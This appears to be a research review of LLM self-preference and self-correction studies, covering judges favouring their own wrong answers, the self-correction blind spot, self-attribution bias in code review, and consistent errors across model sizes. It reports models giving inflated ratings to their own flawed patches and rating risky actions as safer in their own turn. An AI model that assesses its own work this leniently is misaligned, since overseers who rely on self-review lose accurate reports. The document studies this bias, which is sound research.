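*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) found a similar pattern in reading comprehension. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words and gave a short reason for each answer. Each model then judged pairs of answers in which only one was right, and had to choose one. The analysis excluded any choice that changed when the two answers were shown in the opposite order.

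DeepSeek-V3, the strongest of the five models, judged its own answer better in 73% of comparisons, when it was actually better in 66%. Weaker models underrated themselves. Random mistakes would have made strong models underrate themselves and weak ones overrate themselves, because they pull every estimate towards 50%. For example, if a judge errs on 20% of pairs, regardless of whose answer is better, a model that truly wins 66% of comparisons will pick its own answer in about 60%. One that truly wins 30% will pick its own in 38%. The strong models' overestimates therefore reflect a bias towards their own answers, not just random mistakes.

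Stronger models lost the most judging accuracy when their own answers were wrong. DeepSeek-V3 was a better judge than Llama-4-Scout overall but a worse judge in these cases. However, the five models come from different families, so the comparison is more about strength than size.

Four additional judges complicate the pattern. When choosing between their own wrong answer and a right one, Mistral-Small-24B chose the right one 27% of the time, GPT-OSS-20B 28%, Kimi-K2 29% and GLM-4.5-Air 61%. Kimi-K2 did no worse than Mistral-Small-24B and GPT-OSS-20B, although it is far larger.

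### Recognising an answer or agreeing with it

A model could favour its own wrong answer because it recognises its own writing, or because it still judges the answer correct. Mahbub and Feng tried to separate these two causes by disguising which model wrote the answer.

First, the researchers replaced two words in each judge's own answer with synonyms. The judges then recognised their own answers less often and more often chose the right answer over their own wrong one. The same edits had much less effect when a judge compared two other models' answers, and people who compared 500 pairs of original and edited answers found no difference in quality. So the edits probably worked by making it harder for judges to recognise their own answers, not by making the answers worse.

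Mahbub and Feng next had the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. Self-preference rose, whereas it should have fallen further if style were the whole cause. They infer that once style no longer distinguishes the answers, the judge chooses the one it agrees with, which is usually its own. If so, the judge favours its own wrong answer because it is still making the same mistake, not because the answer is its own.

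A third test swapped the explanations, pairing the judge's chosen option with the other model's reasoning and the other model's option with the judge's reasoning. The three stronger models were more likely to choose the right option when they had written the argument for it themselves. Mahbub and Feng take this as a sign of self-recognition, but a strong model may simply write a more persuasive argument.

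Results from the four additional judges suggest that recognition explains only part of the effect. Mistral-Small-24B recognised its own answers 8% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 76% of the time, yet they stuck to their wrong answers about equally often.

Disguising who wrote an answer can make strong models less accurate judges. Across all pairs with one right answer, the synonym edits improved the accuracy of six of the nine judges but lowered DeepSeek-V3's by about 2.8%. DeepSeek-V3's own answer is usually the right one, so weakening its preference for that answer also turns some correct verdicts into wrong ones.

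### Hard questions or own answers?

Roytburg and colleagues object that none of these figures shows that a judge treats its own errors differently from other models' errors. The same selection problem applies here, because the measure covers only questions that the judge got wrong, and the judge may favour a wrong answer to those questions no matter who wrote it.

Their control keeps the question, the judge and the right answer the same, and replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. For each question,

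excess = (probability that the judge chooses its own wrong answer) − (probability that it chooses the substitute)

If several other models also got the question wrong, the second term is their average. A positive excess means that the judge is more likely to choose its own error than someone else's. On MATH500, for example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1% and the substitutes 34.1%, an excess of 20.0 points. (These figures use the probabilities behind the judge's choice, so they differ from those of Chen and colleagues, who counted final verdicts.)

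Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 16 models and nine datasets. The excess was positive and statistically significant in 28 of 54 comparisons. It was strongly negative in the reproduction of the original summary experiment, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were about 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own inferior summary than another model's. However, the summaries substituted for GPT-4's came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, so they may have been better.

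The paper describes its headline figure of 89.6% in two ways. The abstract can be read to mean that the results that remained significant make up 89.6% of all self-preference. The introduction gives 89.6% as the share that the judge's uncertainty accounts for, which is nearly the opposite. The detailed results support the introduction, since the control lowered self-preference by an average of 89.6% across the comparisons, leaving out the summaries.

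The average reduction makes the bias look slightly smaller than it is. In 16 of the 50 comparisons, the reduction was more than 100% because the judge chose other models' wrong answers more readily than its own. Capping those reductions at 100% lowers the average to about 85%. The reduction also varied widely between judges. On knowledge questions, the control removed all of the bias for Llama-3.2-3B but left Qwen2.5-72B with 19.3 of its original 62.0 points.

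### The effect of size after the correction

The clearest results on size come from AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. The table shows how often Qwen2.5 judges chose an inferior answer over a better one by Llama-3.1-70B:

| Judge | Own inferior answer | Other models' inferior answers | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
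| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest judge was guessing, so it treated all answers alike. Larger judges chose fewer inferior answers, both their own and other models', but they improved much more on other models' answers. The self-critique deficit (last column) therefore widened with size, even though the 32B model rejects far more of its own inferior answers than the small models do (first column).

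AlpacaEval has no answer key, so three other language models decided by majority vote which answer was better. The three tests with checkable answers avoid this weakness. Their results are less regular, but mostly point the same way. The table shows the excess in percentage points:

| Judge | Mathematics | Knowledge | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.5 | 2.8 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.4 | 10.3 | 6.6 |
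| Qwen2.5 14B | −2.8 | 12.9 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.4 | 17.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.0 | 19.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | −5.1 | −12.6 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −4.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | −2.1 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | −3.8 | 23.3 | 9.0 |
| Gemma-2 9B | −1.6 | −5.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 1.4 | 0.9 | 8.4 |

In every family and on every test, the largest models have a higher excess than the smallest. The rise is steadiest on knowledge questions. In mathematics, the Llama models show no sign of favouring their own errors at any size. The Qwen2.5 mathematics results fluctuate, and the figure for Qwen2.5-72B is based on only 20 wrong answers.

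### Are the substitutes equally convincing?

Two wrong answers to the same question may still differ in how convincing they are, and this matters most for the largest judges. Most of the models that can supply a substitute answer are weaker than Qwen2.5-72B, and their errors are probably cruder. Any judge might then prefer the 72B model's error to the substitute, and the resulting excess preference would grow with model size even if judges had no self-bias.

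Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that a substitute could be better or worse than the judge's own answer. They found that judges and their substitutes had similar success rates overall, and they repeated the analysis with two stricter choices of substitute. They read the results as consistent with their main ones, but for the largest judges the differences are informative. The table shows the average excess over the three tests with checkable answers, in points:

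| Judge | All substitutes | From the two models closest in accuracy | With the same wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12.8 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 11.6 | 3.9 | 11.8 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 4.4 | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.8 | −3.9 | −3.1 |

When the substitutes came from models of similar ability, the excess shrank for all four judges, and only Qwen2.5-72B's excess was still about twice its standard error. Therefore, at least part of the original excess probably came from strong models making more convincing mistakes.

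The last column compares two explanations of the same wrong final answer. Believing that answer gives a judge no reason to prefer one explanation over the other, yet three of the four larger judges clearly preferred their own. The other seven judges, all with 27 billion parameters or fewer, showed no excess preference for their own. Either the larger models favour their own way of arguing, or they argue better. Other strong judges could settle this by comparing the same pairs.

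Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before the verdict reduces the excess, and found the benefit inconsistent. In mathematics, the excess rose for three of five judges, including from about −3 to 18 points for Qwen2.5-14B. On knowledge questions, it fell for all five, but four of them still became more likely to choose their own wrong answers. Their excess fell only because their rate of choosing other models' wrong answers rose even more. The comparison is rough because the two conditions covered different numbers of errors, but it suggests that some of the benefit Chen and colleagues found came from better judging in general.

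### Wrong answers compared with right ones

A model might favour all of its own answers equally, right or wrong, or it might have a specific difficulty recognising its own mistakes. Either problem would let errors through. *Verification Mirage*, a medical-image study, found that all six of its models accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors. It also tested whether the models favoured their own correct answers just as much.

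The test used 1,200 answers, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each model on each dataset. Every model judged each answer separately, without knowing which model wrote it. After adjustment for differences between judges, generators and datasets, models accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers. For right answers, the difference was 10.5 points. The preference was therefore 7.1 points stronger for wrong answers (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0).

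So well over half of the excess on wrong answers also appears on right ones. A model that reads the image the same way each time would favour its own answers whether they were right or wrong. In a related test, models answered the question again without seeing the wrong answer, and 79% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it.

The additional 7.1 points are less secure, because they vary a great deal between models:

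| Model | Excess on own wrong answers (points) | Excess on own right answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| Lingshu-7B | 18.7 | 4.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 18.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 5.8 | 12.9 |

Three of the six models were clearly more lenient towards their own wrong answers than towards their own right ones. Without Gemma-4, the average difference would be about 3 points. All six models are small, so the study cannot show whether the difference grows with size.

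The study also tried to make models less likely to agree with their earlier answers. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer, and the disagreement between the two answers becomes a specific question about the image, such as which side a finding is on. A fresh copy of the model then looks for that detail without seeing either answer. When simply asked whether their own answers were correct, the models accepted 71% of the wrong ones on average, compared with about 40% under this method. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, also rose, so they were not just rejecting more of everything. The same small models could therefore find many of the errors they had accepted under ordinary checking.

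### Differences between families

Two other studies from 2026 suggest that weaker and smaller models also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked eight answers to medical questions, including their own. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed it. Comparing judges on the same answer removes the effect of the answer's quality, which the substitute test does not do. Every judge favoured its own answers, including the two Qwen models whose answers ranked last. However, the rankings do not separate wrong answers from right ones.

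*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) had judges grade answers against criteria from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Gemma judges tended to overrate Gemma models, and one of the smallest, Gemma-4B, overrated itself by nearly 11 points. Llama judges did not strongly favour themselves or other Llama models. Bias was comparatively low on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to check.

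## Does a model miss an error because it appears as its own?

To some extent, models do miss errors because the errors appear as their own. Ordinary chat models often continue past an error in their own reply that they would correct in a user's message, and models can judge their own code less accurately in the conversation where they wrote it than in a new one. But telling a model that it wrote something makes little difference, and small models fail to correct most of the errors they naturally make even when these appear to come from a user. The available results don't show a consistent change with model size.

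The evidence comes from experiments that show a model the same error twice and change only who seems to have made it. The question is equally hard both times, so the results don't need to be corrected for difficulty.

### The same error in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested 14 open-weight models, all without long reasoning, by putting the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply and then letting the model continue. The two versions differ in where the error falls relative to the chat markers that separate the user's text from the model's. In Tsui's example, the question is "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" and the error is "The answer is 3". The model ended its turn without correcting the error in its own reply, but when the error was in the user's message, it replied that the answer was 2.

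There are three sets of problems:

- SCLI5 ("Self-Correct Like I am 5") has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, each with a wrong answer.
- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 grade-school mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 wrote a mistake into one step of each solution.
- PRM800K-SC has 448 harder mathematics problems, with mistakes that language models really made.

In the two mathematics sets, the model sees the faulty working before it has given a final answer, so it can still change course. It succeeds if it ends up with the right answer. Tsui then defines the self-correction blind spot as

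blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's own turn) / (success rate with the error in the user's message)

If a model succeeds on 80 of 100 problems when the error is in the user's message and on 20 when the error is in the model's own turn, the blind spot is 1 − 20/80 = 75%. A blind spot of zero means the model succeeds equally often in both cases.

The average blind spot was 64.5%. The table shows average success rates for the 14 models and the blind spots calculated from those averages. The last column shows the results when Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

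| Problems | Error in user's message | Error in model's turn | Blind spot | Model's turn, with "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 45% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 68% | 50.4% |

The effect also appears outside mathematics and in closed models. The blind spot averaged 62.8% for four models on puzzles about logic and about tracking objects as people swap them. On the original three sets, it averaged 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

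These figures are weaker evidence about self-critique than they seem, because neither version asks the model to check anything. When the error is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply and can succeed by solving the problem and ignoring the error, whereas an error in its own turn requires it to interrupt itself. Some models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B, often wrote nothing further, which Tsui counted as a failure. The blind spot therefore measures how often a model corrects itself unprompted, not how well it can find a flaw when asked.

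Moving the error also changes both who seems to have written it and whether the model is starting a new turn or continuing an old one. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the two changes, and so describes the cause as conversational role rather than authorship.

### Why models continue past their own errors

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Since adding one word cannot give a model new arithmetic skills, Tsui concludes that the models could already correct these errors but weren't doing so.

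That conclusion seems right for most of the inserted errors, but "Wait" more than cancels the effect of position. On PRM800K-SC, Llama-3.3-70B succeeded on 36% of problems when the error was in the user's message and on 46% when the error was in its own turn, followed by "Wait". The word is a strong hint that something is wrong, which the user's version lacks. Every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so these results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

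Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use in post-training. In five widely used collections of chat examples, at least three quarters of the examples contain no words like "Wait" or "However" that mark a correction. This is probably because people who write example answers usually leave out their false starts. By contrast, the median example contains 30 correction words in one collection of reasoning written by models and 170 in another.

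If the training examples cause the blind spot, training on different ones should remove it. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. Models trained to reason at length, which have seen many such examples, had small blind spots or negative ones, meaning they did better with errors in their own turn.

Tsui also looked for the effect inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Tsui recorded each model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) at the last word of the error, once with the error in the model's own turn and once with it in the user's turn, and subtracted one set from the other. The difference, averaged over many problems, gives a direction that represents whether the text is in the model's turn or the user's. Tsui then shifted the activations along this direction, towards the user's turn, while the model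 continued from an error in its own turn.

This made the models correct more errors. At a moderate strength, Llama's success rate on GSM8K-SC rose from 1.9% to 25.8% and Qwen's from 19.0% to 31.4%, while a push of the same size in a random direction changed almost nothing. The direction computed on GSM8K-SC also worked on PRM800K-SC. This is good evidence that the model's representation of whose turn it is affects whether it corrects an error. But this effect explains only part of the gap, since with the error in the user's message, Llama's success rate was 65.2% and Qwen's was 89.5%. "Wait" seems to work largely through a separate mechanism.

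### A mathematical theory and its problems

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a different explanation, in which an error in the model's own text grows as the model keeps writing. Let h_t be the network's internal state at word t, and let the matrix J_t describe how a small change in one state alters the next. Multiplying these matrices over T words gives

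F = J_T × … × J_2 × J_1

which describes how a disturbance at the start affects the state at the end. The spectral radius ρ is the size of the largest eigenvalue of F, and it determines whether a disturbance grows or fades if F acts on it again and again. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. The error then never fades, and the model comes to treat the wrong continuation as at least as likely as the right one.

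They make four assumptions:

1. Each step can magnify a disturbance only by a limited amount.
2. The state at each word equals the state at the previous word plus an update.
3. The largest eigenvalue of F occurs only once.
4. Each update during reinforcement learning is limited in size. (Only their results about training need this.)

The second assumption doesn't describe standard language models. In a transformer, the network design behind nearly all of them, each layer adds an update to the state that the layer below produced for the same word. Information about earlier words arrives through a separate mechanism called attention. The theory also treats a user's error as text but a model's own error as a disturbance in its internal state. In Tsui's experiment, the experimenter inserted both errors as text, so this distinction doesn't apply to the result the theory is meant to explain.

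The account of "Wait" has a further problem. Petrova and Vejsiu define κ as the relative size of the change that a word makes to the internal state, and say that the word triggers correction when

κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

With ρ = 0.95, the threshold is about 0.03, and they put κ for "Wait" at about 0.24. But by their theory, a model with ρ = 0.95 has no blind spot to remove. A model with a blind spot has ρ of at least 1, which makes the threshold zero or negative, so any word should work. They acknowledge that the threshold is vacuous in that range. Their proof also first derives the condition with the opposite inequality, then reverses it without a good reason.

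In their measurements on text models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had ρ above 1 and blind spots above 60%, while two reasoning models had ρ below 1 and blind spots below 10%. With only two models of each kind, any other difference between reasoning models and ordinary ones would fit these results equally well. Tsui's explanation, based on training examples, has much better support.

### Inserted errors and natural ones

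Tsui inserted errors on purpose, because a model that fails to correct its own error may simply lack the knowledge to do so. If the model corrects an error in a user's message but not the same error in its own turn, the failure must have some other cause. This method isolates the effect of position well, but it doesn't show how much position matters for the errors that models actually make.

To find out, Tsui took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own errors as part of a user's message. The blind-spot formula is useless here, because the success rate in the model's own turn is zero by definition. The useful figure is the share of errors that the model corrects once they appear to be the user's:

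| Model | Source of errors | Number of errors | Corrected when shown as the user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | 198 | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | 172 | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | 274 | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Factual questions (RewardBench 2) | 76 | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual questions (RewardBench 2) | 130 | 10.8% |
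| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 138 | 4.3% |

At least about nine in ten natural errors remained when only their position changed. When inserted errors appeared in the user's message, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 89.5% of GSM8K-SC problems and 57.6% of PRM800K-SC problems.

The same selection problem explains part of this contrast, since the natural test contains only questions the model had failed. ProcessBench also includes olympiad problems that are very hard for models of this size. Without its two hardest sources, the share of corrected errors rises to between 10.5% and 12.5%, which is still low.

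Tsui treats 4.3–10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. This is reasonable, but the share that it missed because they appeared as its own could be smaller. The test includes only questions that the model got wrong on its first attempt, and a second attempt will sometimes succeed for unrelated reasons. A useful control would be to have the model answer the same questions again without seeing its earlier answer. If it also got 5–10% right that way, little of the 4.3–10.8% could be attributed to the errors appearing as its own.

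An inserted-error test is therefore useful for studying one cause of failed self-correction, but it doesn't reliably predict how often a model will catch its own mistakes. A model could have no blind spot on inserted errors and still miss nearly all the errors it makes itself.

### Rating code in the conversation that produced it

Most people who use self-critique ask for it explicitly. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether position still matters when they do. In the code-correctness experiment, models wrote patches (proposed changes to a program) for real problems reported on GitHub. The team chose problems that a weaker Llama model had failed to solve, so that many patches would be plausible but wrong. A patch counted as correct if it passed the software's own tests.

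The model then rated how likely its patch was to be correct, on a ten-point scale, in three formats:

- In a fresh context, the patch appears in a user's message in a new conversation.
- In the previous-turn format, the patch appears as the model's last reply, and the user asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn format, the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.

Khullar and colleagues used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patch that passes the tests has a higher rating than a randomly chosen patch that fails, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

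| Format | AUROC on the model's own patches | Pairs in the wrong order, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | 1 |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 8 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 11 |

A model that reviews its code in the original conversation is too generous mainly when the code is wrong. The AUROC fell because ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones. Raising every rating by the same amount would not have changed the order of the patches, so the AUROC would have stayed the same.

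The drop didn't appear with patches by a different model. For those, the AUROC was 0.99 even when the patch appeared in the reviewing model's own turn. Khullar and colleagues conclude that the bias depends on the model recognising its own answer in some way, and that tests on other models' work will miss it. (The paper is inconsistent about which models these figures describe. The text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, while a figure caption describes GPT-5 rating its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's. If the caption is right, the reviewer changed along with the authorship, which weakens this comparison but not the one in the table.)

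Telling the model who wrote the text had little effect. In a related test with insecure patches, the team told the model that it had written the patch, that another model had written it, or nothing about who wrote it. A given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other across the three conditions. Where the patch appeared affected the model's treatment of it much more. Models also tended to rate risky actions as safer when the actions appeared in their own turn.

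A LessWrong post about the paper, also called *Self-Attribution Bias*, includes a discussion of whether models also favour their own patches in a fresh context. One commenter proposed testing for favouritism by comparing the ratings two models give their own patches with the ratings they give each other's, which cancels out differences in the models' strictness and patch quality. The team's charts showed hardly any favouritism in a fresh context but a clear amount in the previous-turn format.

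If this holds up, most of the self-critique deficit on this task comes from the conversation and disappears in a fresh context. That fits the results with web agents but not those with medical images, where models favoured their own errors even when they judged each answer separately.

One reason for caution is that an AUROC of 0.99 is remarkably high for a model judging its own code, since models in other studies accept many of their own errors. The same commenter also noticed that in a fresh context almost every reviewer seemed to rate GPT-5's patches lower than those of the much smaller GPT-5 nano, which raises doubts about how well the ratings track quality. Another commenter wondered how much of the effect comes from the model seeing the patch twice and how much from writing it.

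Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's Self-Correction Bench, but when Khullar and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer before judging how harmful its code was, the bias didn't consistently shrink. Perhaps reasoning training teaches a model to interrupt itself without making it judge finished work more strictly.

### Reviewing in a separate session

If the original conversation makes a model lenient, pasting only the finished work into a new one should help. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, which produced 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean. The model then planted five errors in each piece, in separate sessions, and reviewed the results under four conditions. Each condition had three runs, but Song later excluded one run from the condition with a single same-session review.

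| Review | Planted errors caught | Complaints that matched a planted error | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, finished work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6 |
| Original session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1 |
| New session, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8 |
| Original session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7 |

The F1 score combines the first two columns. A review in a new session scored significantly higher than a second review in the original session (p = 0.004), but not significantly higher than a single review there (p = 0.26). It scored slightly higher than the single review because it made fewer complaints that matched no planted error, not because it caught more errors.

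The first version of the paper reported that the new session had a clear advantage over a single review. In a later version, Song explains that this advantage came from the first of the three runs, in which the new session scored 37.2 against 25.7. In the second run, it scored 25.0 against 28.6. Song excluded the third same-session run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the results files, so they may not be raw model output. Including that run would make the new session significantly better than all three alternatives.

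The comparison has other weaknesses. The new-session reviews were mostly in English and the same-session reviews in Korean. English may have helped the model, but the program that scored the reviews compared their wording with Korean descriptions of the errors, which may have lowered the English reviews' scores. The single same-session reviewer could also see the original request, while the new-session reviewer could not. Adding the request to a new session was associated with a lower score, so hiding the request may matter as much as changing the session.

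In the later study of second models, Song used the same data to check whether Claude finds different errors in a new session. On average, a new-session review and a same-session review shared 59.9% of their findings, compared with 52.2% for two new-session reviews and 61.8% for two same-session reviews. Changing the session therefore made no visible difference to which errors Claude found. Changing the model made more difference, with an overlap of 46.1% between Claude and GPT-5.4 and 36.5% between Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

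Song's weak result and the strong one from Khullar and colleagues may both be correct, because they used different kinds of errors. In Khullar and colleagues' code experiment, the model had made the errors itself, and the original conversation contained the faulty attempt as its own work. Song's errors came from separate sessions, so the original conversation contained no reasoning that led to them, and starting a fresh session removed nothing that would make the model defend them. Having the model review natural errors in both the original session and a fresh one, with the same information and in the same language, would better test whether a fresh session helps.

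### Is the effect smaller in larger models?

Tsui describes the blind spot as consistent across model sizes. It does appear at every size, but its magnitude varies a great deal. The table shows success rates on PRM800K-SC, with the blind spot calculated from them:

| Model | Error in user's message | Error in model's turn | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 18.1% | 2.0% | 89% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 35.9% | 24.6% | 31% |
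| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.6% | 14.1% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 61.2% | 15.4% | 75% |
| Qwen3 14B | 70.5% | 25.4% | 64% |
| Qwen3 32B | 75.4% | 8.3% | 89% |
| Qwen3 30B (3B active) | 77.9% | 19.4% | 75% |
| Qwen3 235B (22B active) | 78.6% | 34.8% | 56% |

The last two models use only some of their parameters for each word, so they are best compared with each other. As models get larger, the blind spot shrinks sharply in Llama, stays about the same in Qwen2.5, and shrinks in some Qwen3 comparisons but grows in others. The two Llama models come from slightly different releases, so their training may account for some of the difference between them.

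Qwen2.5's blind spot shrank with scale on the easier problems. On GSM8K-SC, the 7B model had a blind spot of 79%. The 72B model succeeded on 58.0% of problems with the error in its own turn, so its blind spot was at most 42%, which assumes it succeeded on every problem with the error in the user's message. By the same reasoning, the blind spot shrank from 18% to at most 8% on the trivial questions. It was also smaller in the 70B Llama model than in the 8B one on both sets.

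On the two kinds of puzzle, however, the larger Llama model had the larger blind spot:

| Model | Puzzle | Error in user's message | Error in model's turn | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Tracking objects | 24.6% | 7.3% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Tracking objects | 93.1% | 12.7% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Logical deduction | 20.8% | 14.0% | 33% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Logical deduction | 69.4% | 37.1% | 47% |

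The 70B model had higher success rates than the 8B model in every column, including for errors in its own turn. Its blind spot was still larger because its advantage was even greater for errors in the user's message. A blind spot, like a self-critique deficit, can therefore widen even as models get better at handling their own errors.

There is less evidence about how model size affects ratings given on request. Khullar and colleagues rank their models by change in rating for only one task, in which models judged the harmfulness of essays they had not written. GPT-5 nano became 1.27 points harsher on a ten-point scale when an essay appeared to be its own, GPT-5 mini 0.15 points harsher and the full GPT-5 0.65 points harsher. GPT-OSS 20B became 0.10 points more lenient, and the 120B version 0.41 points harsher. Leniency did not grow with size in either family.

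The team says that smaller and open-weight models tended to shift more across four question-answering tasks. On the essays, though, Gemma-3-27B and GPT-5 nano shifted the most, both towards harsher ratings. These tasks also used text by other authors, where the bias is weak, so they are a poor guide to how a large model rates its own work.

The clearest difference in Tsui's data is between two 70B models: Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning that includes errors and corrections. On the object-tracking puzzles, DeepSeek's model succeeded 95.0% of the time when the error was in its own turn, compared with 12.7% for Meta's. Its blind spot was 2% on these puzzles and 23% on logical deduction, compared with 86% and 47% for Meta's.

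## Which of their own errors do larger models fail to see?

Larger models make far fewer of the errors that they could catch by checking again. The errors they miss are mostly ones they would repeat on a second check, because they have a fact wrong or lack it, and in the available data these errors do not become rarer with size. Another model can catch some of them, but the strongest models tend to make the same mistakes, so a second model helps less than it would if their errors were unrelated.

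### Slips and consistent errors

Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 correctly nine times in ten, but this time writes 398 instead of 408. To check its answer, it does the multiplication again, probably gets 408, and rejects 398. Even if it makes another mistake, it will probably get a different wrong number and still see that the two results disagree.

Suppose the model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia and gives that answer 98 times out of 100. When it checks the answer "Sydney", it relies on the same error and accepts the answer about 98% of the time. Taking a majority vote over many more answers wouldn't help either. Missing knowledge has the same effect if the model always falls back on the same guess. If its guesses vary, rechecking reveals the uncertainty, but not which guess is right.

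A model's catch rate therefore depends on its mix of errors. Suppose models of every size catch 90% of their slips and 5% of their consistent errors. A small model that makes 40 slips and 10 consistent errors would catch 73% of its errors, while a large model that makes 5 slips and 10 consistent errors would catch 33%. The large model is just as good at catching each kind of error, but slips make up a smaller share of its errors. This could partly explain why better solvers accepted more of their own wrong answers in the 37-model study.

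### Consistent errors do not fall with size

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted both kinds of error in Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion, using questions from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. They first recorded each model's default answer, generated by picking the most probable word at every step. If that answer was wrong, they had the model answer 15 more times with some randomness. They counted the error as consistent only if all 16 answers meant the same thing, which a program judged by testing whether each answer implied the others.

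As the models grew, inconsistent errors fell sharply, while the number of consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' errors on these questions.

Large models don't necessarily keep the false beliefs of small ones. A large model may have lost some of those beliefs and become more consistent on other questions it still gets wrong. Mistakes in the answer key would also look like consistent errors that persist at any model size.

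There is some evidence that larger models do repeat themselves more without being right more often. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed results from 53 participants in a graduate course, who had GPT-4.1 models answer each question 50 times. On GPQA, the multiple-choice science test, the most common answer was right 48% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 52% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. But GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong in every participant's run on 28% of the questions, compared with 14% for mini. (Confidently wrong means that at least 80% of the 50 answers agreed and at most 30% were right.)

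Some of this consistency may come from a habit of picking the same letter, such as option C, whatever the answer beside it. When Ding shuffled the answer options, mini's most common answer kept the same content on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Step-by-step reasoning also made mini's repeated answers more accurate. Among the answers it gave at least 80% of the time, 28% were wrong when it reasoned step by step, compared with 39% when it answered directly.

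Some errors in mathematics are also systematic. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used simple problems whose numbers the experimenter can vary. On one problem, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures occurred when the number of cups of water was 1. On another, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred with the fraction 2/7. These are extreme cases, but a model that checks such an answer by solving the problem again is likely to fail on the same number.

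### Can a model detect its consistent errors at all?

Tan and colleagues tested several ways of detecting errors, including a simple self-critique in which the model judges whether its own answer is true. The detector uses the probability that the model gives to the word "True". The table shows the AUROC, for which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Model | Science, inconsistent errors | Science, consistent errors | Trivia, inconsistent errors | Trivia, consistent errors |
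|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
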